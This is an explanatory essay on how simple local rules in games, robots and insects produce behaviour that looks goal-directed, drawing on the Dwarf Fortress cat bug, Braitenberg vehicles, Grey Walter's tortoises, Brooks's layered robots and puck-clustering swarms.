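# How simple rules combine into goal-directed behaviour nobody designed

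## What it means for behaviour to have a goal nobody designed

Some robots, computer programs and animals follow simple rules but act as if they were pursuing a goal that is not in the rules and that nobody planned. Biologists study this pattern in flocks and insect colonies, and programmers tend to run into it in their own code. The rules are usually *local rules*, which use only what a single component can sense or store, not the state of the whole system. *Scripted agents*, which are robots, game characters and programs whose rules a person wrote by hand, are the easiest cases to study because one can read the rules and check that the goal is missing.

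Some surprises of this kind involve no goal, not even an apparent one. A bug in a video game is a good first example because its programmer later explained what caused it.

### The drunken cats of December 2015

Dwarf Fortress is a fantasy simulation in which the player looks after a colony of dwarves. Tarn Adams, who signs himself Toady One, writes all of its code. On 1 December 2015 he released a version that added taverns. *Dwarf Fortress Development Log* (Toady One, 2015) lists among the new features that alcohol now caused inebriation, erratic behaviour, unconsciousness and death. Two days later, in *Cats dying for no reason*, the player FortunaDraken (2015) reported on the game's bug tracker that two cats had died covered in vomit, with no sign of a fight.

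Adams went through the causes in an interview for PC Gamer's *How cats get drunk in Dwarf Fortress*. Five rules, some of them written years apart and for unrelated purposes, had fed into one another:

1. Dwarves in a tavern drink from mugs, and mugs sometimes spill, which leaves alcohol on the floor.
2. A creature that walks through a liquid carries some of it away on its feet. Adams had written this about eight years earlier so that creatures could track blood around, but the code now worked for any liquid.
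3. Cats lick themselves clean.
4. Whatever a cat licks off, it swallows. Adams added this on a whim (cats get hairballs, so they must swallow something) and set the amount at a full dose, which for alcohol meant a whole mug.
5. The game scales the effect of alcohol to the size of the body, and a whole mug in a cat-sized body is poison.

The players and the programmer took five days to work this out. FortunaDraken had confined the second cat to a food store with no drink in it, and could not see how it had reached any alcohol "unless they're deliberately running out to get it". Another player filed a separate report blaming the tavern keepers for serving animals. A moderator noticed that only cats seemed to suffer. On 5 December another player asked whether drink was spilling onto the cats, who then cleaned themselves, and two days later someone else found that the cats' self-cleaning action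 carried a tag for swallowed substances. Adams confirmed the guess on 8 December and weakened the effect of anything a creature licks off its own body, leaving all five rules in place. The fix came out on 12 December. He kept the report open until players had tested it, because he was not sure he had found the only cause, and closed it in February 2016. In Stack Overflow's *700,000 lines of code, 20 years, and one developer* (2021), he still called it his favourite bug and attributed it to one wrong number.

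Nobody had foreseen that the cats would die, but the cats were not pursuing a goal either. FortunaDraken suspected that they were seeking alcohol, which can be checked, because a cat seeking alcohol would change its path when the puddle moved and try another door when it found the first one shut. In Adams's account, nothing connects a cat's route with the alcohol, so if someone mopped the floor, the same cat would take the same walk and stay sober. The confined cat did look like evidence of a goal, since it came to the same end although the player had closed the obvious route. That is the right sort of evidence to look for, but here there was a more ordinary explanation, which is that wet feet can carry a liquid some way from where it fell. Nobody on the tracker established how that cat got wet.

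### Persistence and plasticity

In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of biology, chiefly Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, worked out what separates a pursued end from a mere result. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, restate their answer as two properties. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to find such a course from a variety of starting points. In their example, the noise of passing whales may pull a homing torpedo aside, but it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. It also finds the ship whether the crew launch it from the south or from the west. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, presents Nagel's notion of plasticity as also including the ability to reach the goal by different routes. As a working definition, then, *goal-directed behaviour* reaches the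 same end from different starting points and by different routes, and recovers when something disturbs it.

A thermostat is about the simplest example of goal-directed behaviour. It compares the room's temperature with a set point, switches the heating on when the room is too cold and, in a system that also cools, switches the cooling on when the room is too warm. The room ends up near the set point whether it started cold or hot, and if somebody opens a window in January, the heating runs for longer. The temperature can reach the set point only by rising or falling, and the goal is shown on the dial. But somebody designed every part of the thermostat, including its goal.

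The definition lets in too much. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom, and returns there after a push, but Nagel did not want to call it goal-directed. He therefore also required the system to have several parts that respond to changes in one another, so that one part makes up for a deviation in another. The thermostat's sensor, switch and heater do this, while the marble has only gravity and the shape of the bowl. Okasha finds this extra condition somewhat obscure. He also questions the assumption, shared by Nagel and his opponents, that they already knew which cases were goal-directed and could fit their definitions to them. Lee and McShea drop the search for a strict boundary, measure the two properties separately and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Others, such as Barandiaran and Rama in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*,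 set stricter conditions. They require an action to begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances on the way, and end in a meaningful manner, by success or by coherent abandonment. A thermostat compensates for disturbances but arguably does little else that they require.

The dispute is a smaller problem for scripted agents than it seems, because anyone who can read the rules can check whether some part of the system detects a deviation and corrects it, without relying on intuitions about marbles.

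A goal also differs from the benefit of reaching it. Okasha borrows the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of the day. Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial lamps can establish this. Natural selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. In the sense used here, the goal is whatever the behaviour restores when someone interferes with it, which in this case is the light level.

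### Three ways in which nobody designed it

The phrase "nobody designed it" is also imprecise. It covers at least three situations, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Sometimes a designer wants an outcome but doesn't write it into any rule. The standard example is the bird animation program in Reynolds (1987), *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*. Reynolds wanted a convincing flock without having to script every bird's path, so he programmed single birds, or "boids", and let them interact. Each boid steers away from flockmates that are too close, matches its speed and heading to those nearby, and moves towards the centre of those nearby. Each rule produces a request for acceleration. The program adds up the requests in order of priority, starting with collision avoidance, until their combined size exceeds the boid's maximum acceleration, then trims the last one to fit. In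 an emergency, avoidance can therefore use all the available acceleration. Reynolds had tried averaging the requests, but two that pointed in nearly opposite directions cancelled out, and the boid was liable to fly straight into an obstacle.

None of the boids' rules refers to the flock, yet boids that start at random positions with random headings gather, line up and turn together. If they start too tightly packed, they first burst outwards. A flock that meets an obstacle can split and pass it on both sides, and small flocks that wander for long enough in a confined region eventually join into one. The boids therefore reach the same end from different starting points and recover to some extent from disturbances. Reynolds remarked that natural flocks give a strong impression of central control.

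It is less clear how far the flock itself pursues anything. After a split, no rule draws the two halves back together, and they rejoin only if they happen to come close again. This is because each boid responds only to its neighbours, which also makes the motion look right. In an earlier version, every boid steered for the centre of the entire flock, and scattered boids all converged on the middle at once. When Reynolds needed a flock to go somewhere, he designed that goal in the ordinary way, by giving every boid the same target. That leaves cohesion as the only possible goal missing from the rules, and even that is fairly close to the instruction to stay near one's neighbours. Still, Reynolds wrote that with deadlines approaching, the boids "seem to have a mind of their own", and he had certainly not designed everything the flocks did.

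In other systems, the designer sets the goal but leaves open how to reach it. An *undesigned means* is a way of reaching a designed goal that the designers did not foresee. Route-finding in Dwarf Fortress is a mild example, since Adams expected characters to walk around obstacles. The program gives a dwarf a destination, and a standard search algorithm called A* finds a path to it. Adams cannot set the path in advance because the map constantly changes, and water can cut a fortress in two. He told Stack Overflow that the game keeps track of which areas connect on foot, so characters rarely search for a path that does not exist. Cases where the means surprises the designer are more instructive.

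In the remaining case, nobody foresaw either the end or the means. An *undesigned end* is an outcome that a system reliably reaches although no rule states it and no designer intended it. Flocking does not qualify, since Reynolds wanted flocks. A possible example appears in Adams's log for the same December as the cats. While the program was generating the history of a new world, vampires preyed on the cities and eventually kept them from growing past the smallest size. Adams had not meant to limit the cities' growth, and he added purges of vampires to stop this. Small cities would count as an *end* in the sense defined above if a city that Adams had enlarged by hand would have shrunk back, but he had no reason to try this. If the city would not have shrunk back, the small cities were a side effect that happened to recur, as with the cats.

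Evolving programs offer a stronger candidate, though their agents are no longer scripted. In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper filled a grid of 20 by 20 squares with agents that could turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the agent in front. A small neural network controlled each agent, and a string of bits that mutated from parent to child determined the network's wiring. The experimenters set no score for selecting the best agents. In every run, the first kind of agent to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. The networks took input from their neighbours' outputs, so circling agents kept one another circling. Later came "rebels", which turned to face the circling agents and held that direction while trying to kill and mate. Channon and Damper stress that their design specified none of this behaviour.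 But it did include killing and mating as actions, and in any such world whatever copies itself best will spread, so the strategy is more clearly undesigned than the goal it serves. The return of circling in every run is good evidence that the outcome is reliable, but not much evidence about whether it would recover after a disturbance.

### Emergence and the observer

The usual word for all of this is "emergence", and the philosopher Mark Bedau gave it a usable definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules step after step. His main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living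 cell survives if two or three are. One can work out the entire future of some starting patterns by hand, but the only known way to find out whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, grows for ever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

An old objection is that "emergent" describes only the observer's ignorance, not the system. Hempel and Oppenheim gave the classic version in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* in 1948, arguing that what counts as emergent is relative to what people know at the time. Some definitions are open to this objection. *Varieties of Emergence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level, and one person may expect what another does not. Bedau replies that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not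 anyone has found them. Even an imaginary being with complete information and unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. But he admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino allows no short cut, and bases the claim on experience with such patterns. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also reports Wilson's 2013 objection that a criterion based on what one can derive is still a criterion about knowledge.

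Bedau's definition sorts cases differently from surprise, as the cats show. The poisoning astonished the cats' programmer, so it may count as emergent in Chalmers's sense. But it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because players on the tracker worked out how the rules led to it by reasoning about wet paws and body size, without simulating a tavern. Weak emergence is also different from having a goal. The R pentomino's final state is weakly emergent, but no part of the system detects a departure from that state and corrects for it. Conversely, Bedau remarks in a later paper, *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), that his notion does not apply to typical Braitenberg vehicles, simple carts whose sensors drive their motors and which look very much as if they were seeking or avoiding things.

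Daniel Dennett gave a theory of this "as if" in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and in earlier essays. He described predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, then asking what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. He called this the *intentional stance*, and contrasted it with prediction from the system's physics or from its design. Somebody playing chess against a computer does better to ask which move would be good for it than to trace its circuits. FortunaDraken briefly took the same stance towards a cat and concluded that it was slipping out for a drink, while the players who solved the puzzle looked at the design. Taking the stance does not settle whether the system really has the goal. In biology, for example, researchers explain that a female rat kills malformed offspring because she "knows" they will not survive. Okasha sets out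 three possibilities for such talk: it may be literally true, a human habit projected onto nature, or untrue but still useful for finding explanations. It is more useful when a system has both persistence and plasticity, because someone who knows only the goal can then predict where the system will finish without knowing the route, even if one path is blocked. With a thermostat, this saves almost no work, since its wiring is just as quick to read.

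## Sensors wired to motors: machines that seek and avoid

A thermostat has a dial that shows its target temperature, but some goal-directed machines have no such setting. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a thought experiment about small carts whose sensors drive their wheels directly. Some drive up to a lamp and correct their course on the way, although no part of them stores the lamp's position or an instruction to find it.

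These machines can seek or avoid light because their movements change what their sensors pick up. Light sets the speed of a cart's wheels, and as the cart moves, the light reaching its sensors changes, which adjusts the wheel speeds again. In *Artificial Spacetimes for Reactive Control of Resource-Limited Robots*, Reinhardt and Miskin (2025) built microscopic robots that work this way. They point out that engineers would call this closed-loop control, even though the robots have no computer or memory.

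### Four ways to wire a cart

Braitenberg's best-known carts have two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. The cart steers by running one wheel faster than the other. Pequeño-Zurro, Shaikh and Rañó (2019), in *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking*, give the standard formula:

turning rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) / axle width

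The forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds. A positive turning rate means a left turn, because the right wheel is moving faster than the left.

Suppose the light is on the left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.5. The axle is 10 centimetres wide, and each wheel runs at 10 centimetres per second times the reading of the sensor wired to it. If the wires cross, the left sensor drives the right wheel, which runs at 8 centimetres per second while the left wheel runs at 5. The cart turns left, towards the light, at (8 − 5) / 10 = 0.3 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second. If the wires do not cross, the wheel speeds are swapped and the cart turns away from the light at the same rate.

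The crossed cart seeks the lamp because it keeps correcting its heading after the first turn to the left. As it swings round, the two readings become more equal and the turn slows, until the cart is driving straight at the lamp. If a knock then pushes its nose too far to the left, the right sensor receives more light and the same two wires bring it back. In the uncrossed cart, small errors grow. If it were aimed exactly at the lamp, it would drive straight on, but the slightest deviation would make the readings unequal and turn it further away.

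*Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026) simulates a vehicle with adjustable wiring. A "crossing fraction" sets how much of each sensor's signal goes to the opposite wheel. The vehicle steers away from the light when this fraction is below one half and towards it when the fraction is above one half, with the same average speed in both cases. It turns because its wheels run at different speeds, and its turning rate is proportional to (2 × crossing fraction − 1) multiplied by the difference between the sensor readings. The first factor changes sign at one half, which reverses the direction of the turn.

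The wires in the example are excitatory, meaning that more light makes a wheel run faster. With inhibitory wires, more light makes it run slower. If inhibitory wiring runs each wheel at 10 × (1 − reading) centimetres per second, the wheel wired to the left sensor runs at 2 and the wheel wired to the right sensor runs at 5. The table gives the result for all four wirings. Its descriptions of what happens afterwards follow Shaikh and Rañó (2020), in *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience*, and the names are Braitenberg's, as summarised by Rosenkind (2015), in *Creating Believable, Emergent Behaviour in Virtual Agents, Using a 'Synthetic Psychology' Approach*.

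| Wiring | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | Turn | What happens afterwards | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory, crossed | 5 | 8 | Towards the light | Speeds up and hits the lamp | Aggression |
| Excitatory, uncrossed | 8 | 5 | Away | Slows as it leaves, then stops | Fear |
| Inhibitory, uncrossed | 2 | 5 | Towards the light | Slows and stops near the lamp | Love |
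| Inhibitory, crossed | 5 | 2 | Away | Speeds up as it leaves | Explorer |

The "love" cart does have something like a hidden set point. Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues note that such a vehicle stops at the source only if the designer chooses a speed rule that gives zero at exactly the brightness found there. The cart in the example stops where its sensors read 1. If the lamp is weaker and the readings never exceed 0.7, the cart will still steer towards it but will drive past at 3 centimetres per second.

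Braitenberg held that inventing machines like these is much easier than working out their structure from their behaviour, and called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to Rosenkind, he also remarked that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. In the table, the "aggressive" and "loving" carts both turn left at 17 degrees per second, so someone who measures only the turn cannot tell them apart. Their speeds near the lamp differ, but an observer who measures speed and cannot see the wiring still cannot rule out a hidden computer that calculates where the lamp is.

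Notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg's reminder that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". This is true of the wires, but less clearly true of what they do in surroundings the builder did not have in mind, as real machines had already shown by then.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

The physiologist W. Grey Walter built his first two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. They were unreliable, and in 1951 his technician, W. J. Warren, built six better ones. Walter wanted to find out whether complex behaviour could come from the connections between a few parts, rather than from the number of parts.

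Walter published little about how the tortoises worked, and most of what is now known comes from the roboticist Owen Holland. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* recounts that Holland tracked down a surviving tortoise in 1995, in the basement of Walter's son. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Holland printed Walter's operating notes from about 1960 and compared Walter's claims with photographs taken at his house.

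Each tortoise had a photocell, two miniature valves that amplified its signal, and two relays that switched the motors. One motor drove the front wheel. The other steered it by rotating it, always in the same direction, and the photocell turned with the wheel so that it pointed wherever the wheel was heading. The shell hung on a rubber mount and closed a switch when something pushed it or when the floor sloped. The notes describe four patterns of behaviour:

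- In the dark, the steering motor ran at full speed and the driving motor at half speed, so the tortoise moved in loops while the photocell swept the room.
- Moderate light stopped the steering and put the driving motor at full speed. Because the wheel stayed at whatever angle it had reached, the tortoise usually veered off course, lost the light and began to scan again. Each repetition left it better aimed.
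- Bright light started the steering again at half speed while the driving motor stayed at full speed, and the tortoise veered away.
- Contact with an obstacle fed the amplifier's output back into its input, which made the relays switch to and fro about once a second. The tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was clear, and until then it could not respond to light at all.

As a side effect of the last pattern, the tortoise pushed aside light objects in its way. In time it cleared the floor, and it sometimes seemed to arrange the objects neatly against the wall. Walter took this as an example of how apparently refined behaviour can come from simple reflexes, and later robots gathered objects by related means. A cleared floor is a better candidate for a goal nobody designed than the drunken cats, because a tortoise would presumably clear the same objects again if someone scattered them.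 But the evidence is Walter's own description, and none of the photographs that Holland reproduces shows this behaviour.

The tortoises also recharged themselves when their batteries ran low, although no part of the machine compared the battery's charge with a target. The behaviour came from a quirk of the circuit. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so a lamp that had repelled the tortoise no longer did. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery would turn away from the hutch, while one with a low battery would drive up to the lamp and into the charger, which held it until the battery was full. The lamp would then repel it again.

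The scheme was sound in principle, but Holland found no record that the full cycle ever completely succeeded. Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, if left alone, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp set fire to the original hutch, and nobody ever fitted a charger to its replacement. Photographs confirm that Elsie could find the way into the hutch by its light. A 1950 BBC film is weaker evidence, because someone had almost certainly disabled the robot's steering to make it run straight in.

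Each of Walter's tortoises carried a small headlamp as an indicator, lit only while the steering motor ran. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, which stopped the steering and turned the lamp off. Without the light, the steering started again and relit the lamp. As this cycle repeated, the lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged. In his most famous claim, Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. Two tortoises that met face to face switched each other's lamps off in a similar way.

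The surviving mirror photograph does not show this dance. The tortoises carried candles so that their paths would show up on film, and the brightest light in the picture is the candle on Elsie's back, which stayed lit whatever her motors were doing. She moves back and forth fairly regularly, whereas Walter's published drawing shows a much more irregular path. Holland thinks she was probably approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off, though he allows that a real mirror dance may have happened on another occasion.

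He raises a similar doubt about a photograph of Elsie circling a bright lamp. Walter's laboratory presented it as a search for the best level of light, in which the tortoise came close and then kept its distance. But a tortoise that kept losing the light and scanning again could trace the same path without its rule for bright light ever taking effect. In that case, the tortoise was circling only because it failed to reach the lamp. Inferring the mechanism from the behaviour, which Braitenberg called uphill analysis, is hard here even for someone who has the circuit diagram.

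### Brooks's layers

The tortoise's valves were connected so that the obstacle reflex shut out the response to light. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this kind of priority the basis of his subsumption architecture, which he built up one layer at a time in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages and share no memory.

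The lowest layer of his robot only avoids objects. It treats every object the sonar detects as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, adds up the forces, and turns the robot away if the total is large. A separate module halts the robot if something is straight ahead. With this layer alone, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors.

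The next layer makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and a module called Avoid combines that heading with the repulsion from nearby objects. The result replaces the lower layer's command to the motors. Brooks calls this *suppression*, in which a message from one module replaces another module's input for a set time. He distinguishes it from *inhibition*, which blocks a module's output without replacing it. The lower layer keeps running, and its commands reach the motors again whenever the higher layer isn't sending any.

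A third layer looks for a corridor of free space and sends Avoid its own headings, which replace the random ones. Unlike Braitenberg's carts, this layer stores a goal, as an angle and a distance. When people walked in front of the robot, it made a detour and still reached its original destination. The goal is designed and explicit, but no one planned the detour, which came from avoidance rules that have no information about the destination.

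### Where the loops fail

Brooks's way of combining attraction and repulsion could also stop the robot. If a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. The Avoid module did not respond to the small remaining force, and the robot, as Brooks puts it, "sits still defeated by the obstacle". Reynolds had a similar problem when he averaged his boids' requests. Engineers call such a trap a local minimum, and the two opposing forces could not get the robot out of it. The robot escaped because another module started a search for a new corridor whenever it had been idle for a few seconds.

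Other failures depend on where the robot is pointing. Reinhardt and Miskin analysed light that grows brighter in proportion to the distance from a target, so that the target is the darkest point and each motor slows down as the robot approaches. A robot that starts less than 90 degrees off the target's direction reaches it from any distance, and one that starts at a wider angle escapes. The angle between the robot's heading and the target's direction stays the same, so a robot that starts 60 degrees off spirals inwards and takes twice as long to halve its distance as one aimed straight at the target. In the terms used earlier, the robot's plasticity covers every starting distance but only half of the possible headings. Its persistence has the same limit, since a knock that turns it past 90 degrees sends it away for good.

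A loop can also find its target without settling there. In *Analog control with two Artificial Axons* (2018), the right side of a simulated light-seeking car fired 1.9 times as fast as the left for the same light. The car still found the lamp, but then circled it indefinitely. Shaikh and Rañó describe another vehicle, modelled on a cockroach, that zigzagged in a simulated plume of odour. Its designers reduced the swings by making the wheels respond to how quickly the odour was changing as well as to its strength. In the equations of Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues, a term of this kind makes the vehicle move faster when it faces the source and slower when it faces away, but giving the term too much weight can make the speeds grow without limit.

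Changes in lighting can divert the tortoises because their sensors respond only to brightness. Elsie was once heading for a distant candle when it went behind a polished fire-screen and followed the reflection of the candle on its own back for some time before detecting the distant one again. Elsie eventually reached the distant candle, and Walter's laboratory presented the episode as an example of "pertinacity". The episode also shows that the candles used to record the tortoises' paths could alter those paths, which is why Holland also distrusts the picture of Elmer and Elsie's supposed social life.

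The same dependence on light can be useful to a designer who controls the light. Reinhardt and Miskin simulated robots that crossed a maze without a map, a memory or any sensor for walls. They calculated a fixed pattern of brightness that steered the robots clear of the walls and towards the exit. In a simpler test with real robots, a pattern meant to turn them by 90 degrees turned one by about 82. Simulations suggested that the turning pattern would work for entry angles across a range of about 40 degrees, so the designer would not need to know a robot's exact heading when it arrived.

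## Traces in the environment: how robots and insects gather and build without a plan

Braitenberg's carts react to the world but mostly leave it unchanged. If a machine can also move objects, its actions change what it and other machines encounter later. A group can then gather or build without any member storing a plan. Walter's tortoises may have cleared floors in this way, but the evidence is thin. The evidence is much better for insects and some later robots.

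### Termites and mud balls

*Stigmergy* is coordination through changes that agents make to their shared environment. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959, from the Greek for "goad" and "work", after studying how termites build their nests. Holland and Melhuish (1999), in *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics*, translate part of his definition as "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it."

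Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994) explain in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* how termites make an arch. A termite rolls a small ball of mud containing a trace of pheromone, a scent that other termites respond to. At first it may drop the ball anywhere, but termites are more likely to drop a ball where they sense other balls and a stronger scent. If a few balls happen to land close together, termites add more, and the spot grows into a column. Scent drifts across from neighbouring columns, so termites add more mud on the side facing a neighbour, and the tops of the columns lean towards each other until they meet. Water vapour, carbon dioxide, the presence of the queen and other influences shape the rest of the nest.

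The termites don't need a picture of an arch, and none of them has to meet the termite that laid the previous ball. Science News' *Termite-inspired robots build structures without central command* describes machines that stack foam bricks in a similar way. All such builders need material that stays in place. Holland and Melhuish point out that a change must last long enough to affect later behaviour, which in their view rules out stigmergy in air, water and empty space.

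Holland and Melhuish also include cases in which a trace affects only the result of an action, not the choice of action. They call this passive stigmergy. On a muddy track, a driver can steer as he likes, but the ruts that earlier cars left may take his wheels somewhere else, and his wheels deepen the ruts for the next driver. Passive stigmergy matters a good deal for robots that push objects around.

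### Heaps by mistake

Maris and te Boekhorst built some of the simplest robots that gather objects into heaps, which the subtitle of their 1996 paper, *Exploiting Physical Constraints*, attributes to "behavioral error". The robots had in effect one rule, which was to turn away from any obstacle they detected. *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the robots used two infrared sensors and that the objects were no wider than the gap between the sensors. A robot detected a cube off to one side and turned away, but a cube straight ahead fell into the gap, so the robot pushed it along without detecting it. The robot turned away when a sensor detected something else, and if that was another cube, it left the two next to each other. After many repetitions, the scattered cubes lay in heaps.

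The robots make the floor tidier without aiming to, and people who watched them mistakenly described them as tidying up. Wider cubes would reveal the mistake, because these robots ought to detect them and steer round them, whereas a robot trying to tidy the floor would gather them too.

The steps above don't fully explain the heaps. They don't require a second robot, but Gauci and colleagues report that a single robot formed no heaps. Meetings between robots must therefore contribute something, perhaps by making a robot turn aside and leave its cube in the open, where another robot can collect it.

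### Eighty-one pucks

Beckers and colleagues set out to make robots gather objects on purpose. One of the three was Owen Holland, who soon afterwards tracked down Walter's surviving tortoise. They laid 81 pucks, each 4 centimetres across, on a regular grid in a square arena 2.5 metres wide, and released between one and five robots. Each robot had a C-shaped scoop at the front and two infrared sensors that detected walls and other robots but not pucks. A switch behind the scoop closed when it met the resistance of three or more pucks. The robots followed three rules:

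- If no sensor or switch is active, drive straight ahead. Any pucks in the way slide into the scoop.
- If there is a wall or another robot ahead, turn away from it through a random angle and keep any pucks.
- If the switch closes, reverse for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, then turn through a random angle and drive on.

Avoiding obstacles took priority over dropping pucks. The robots had no radio and no information about their position, and they could not distinguish a group of three pucks from a group of thirty.

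Within about ten minutes, most of the pucks lay in small clusters. The robots then clipped one or two pucks at a time off the edges of clusters and drove them into others, and some clusters grew quickly. In the last and longest stage, two or three large clusters remained. The robots occasionally knocked a puck off one of them and often drove it back into the same cluster. In the runs that Beckers and colleagues plotted, once a cluster had passed about 25 pucks, it stayed the largest. To the experimenters' surprise, every run ended with all 81 pucks in one pile.

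They ran each group size three times. Groups of three robots were the fastest, at roughly two hours on average. Runs with one, two, four or five robots took longer.

### Why one pile remains

The surprise is understandable, because nothing in the rules favours large clusters. Beckers and colleagues found the explanation in the geometry of the collisions.

A robot carrying two pucks will leave them at any cluster it hits, because the next puck it touches closes the switch. Its chance of hitting a given cluster is proportional to the cluster's width, which grows as the square root of the number of pucks. An empty robot can take pucks away only by clipping the edge of the cluster at a shallow angle, so that it catches just one or two. The strip where this works is only slightly narrower on a large cluster than on a small one. A robot carrying a single puck can either add it or take another,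 but it is much more likely to add it.

Suppose the 81 pucks lie in clusters of 4, 16, 25 and 36. The square roots of these sizes are 2, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 17, so the smallest cluster has a 2 in 17 chance of receiving the next puck a robot puts down. For simplicity, suppose also that the next puck a robot takes is equally likely to come from any of the four clusters.

| Pucks in the cluster | Chance of gaining the next puck put down | Chance of losing the next puck taken | Expected change per puck moved |
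|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 25% | −0.13 |
| 16 | 24% | 25% | −0.01 |
| 25 | 29% | 25% | +0.04 |
| 36 | 35% | 25% | +0.10 |

The smallest cluster will probably disappear first. If its pucks go to the two largest, leaving clusters of 16, 26 and 39, the chances of gaining a puck become 26, 33 and 41 per cent, against a 33 per cent chance of losing one. The cluster of 16, which had been nearly stable, is now clearly shrinking, and the cluster of 26 has stopped growing because it gains pucks only as often as it loses them.

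Holland and Melhuish give a general argument for why a single cluster remains. The total number of objects is fixed, so the expected changes across all the clusters must add up to zero. If a cluster's expected gain minus its expected loss also rises with its size, then on average the largest cluster must grow and the smallest must shrink. When the smallest has gone, the same applies to the next smallest, until one is left. Any puck that a robot then knocks loose ends up back in that cluster, because only other pucks can make the robot release it.

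The argument applies only to averages, which are a poor guide to the outcome when the clusters are nearly equal. With clusters of 40 and 41, the larger one receives 50.3 per cent of the pucks, so it gains about one puck for every 300 that the robots move. While the sizes remain this close, chance largely determines which cluster grows. In Holland and Melhuish's own experiments, two equal clusters could remain on opposite sides of the arena for many hours.

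In *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots*, Song, Kim and Shell filmed five robots moving 20 square boxes. For each cluster size, they divided the number of times the robots removed a box by the number of times they added one. In five of the six mixtures of robot behaviour they tried, this ratio fell steadily as clusters grew, as the theory requires. It was also below 1 at every size, meaning that clusters of every size gained more boxes than they lost, which cannot continue with a fixed supply of boxes. The runs stopped after 90 minutes, and few had gathered all 20 boxes by then, so for most mixtures the single pile is a prediction from the measured ratios.

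The finished pile satisfies part of the definition of goal-directed behaviour. Robots keep knocking pucks off it and bringing them back. If one robot breaks down, the others avoid it like any other obstacle and soon collect the pucks it was carrying. But no part of the system counts the piles or detects that there is one too many. The robots carry on in the same way after they have finished, and Beckers and colleagues remark that ants do too. The correction comes from the shape of the clusters and the fixed number of pucks. In this respect the system is closer to the marble in its bowl than to the thermostat, although it does have several parts that respond to changes in one another, as Nagel required.

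Beckers and colleagues also wanted a single pile, though they had expected to need better rules to get it. Gauci and colleagues had a computer choose the rules. Each robot had one sensor, which detected only whether the robot was pointing at an object, another robot or neither, and each of these three readings set the speeds of its two wheels. A program modelled on evolution tried different wheel speeds in simulation and kept those that left the objects least scattered. With the chosen speeds, the robots drove round the outside of the objects and nudged them inwards, a method the experimenters had not designed, although they had chosen the goal. In ten trials with five real robots and 20 objects, an average of 86.5 per cent of the objects were in one cluster after ten minutes.

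### Sorting that nobody planned

Holland and Melhuish came across a result that is harder to credit to the designers. They repeated the puck experiment on a larger scale, with 44 frisbees in an octagonal arena whose sides were 4 metres long. The robots followed much the same rules, except that the switch now closed at two frisbees, so each robot moved only one frisbee at a time. Ten robots took 8 hours and 25 minutes to gather 40 of the 44 frisbees into one cluster, which they counted as finished.

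The work went slowly because the robots had trouble getting frisbees out of medium-sized clusters, so Holland and Melhuish decided to make the clusters looser. They gave each robot a pin that could hook a frisbee's rim, which let it drag the frisbee backwards before letting go. To avoid too much disorder, they had the robots do this with only one of two kinds of frisbee. When a robot hit another frisbee, it dropped a ringed frisbee on the spot, as before, but pulled a plain one back 2.6 frisbee diameters before releasing it.

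After 7 hours and 35 minutes, the arena held a dense core of 17 ringed frisbees, with 11 plain ones and 4 more ringed ones packed around it. Most of the other plain frisbees lay scattered nearby. Holland and Melhuish had wanted faster clustering and "had not thought that it might achieve sorting on its own". They repeated the run four times and each time got a single cluster with the ringed frisbees mainly inside, although some plain ones were trapped among them. The time taken ranged from 2 hours and 45 minutes to more than 25 hours.

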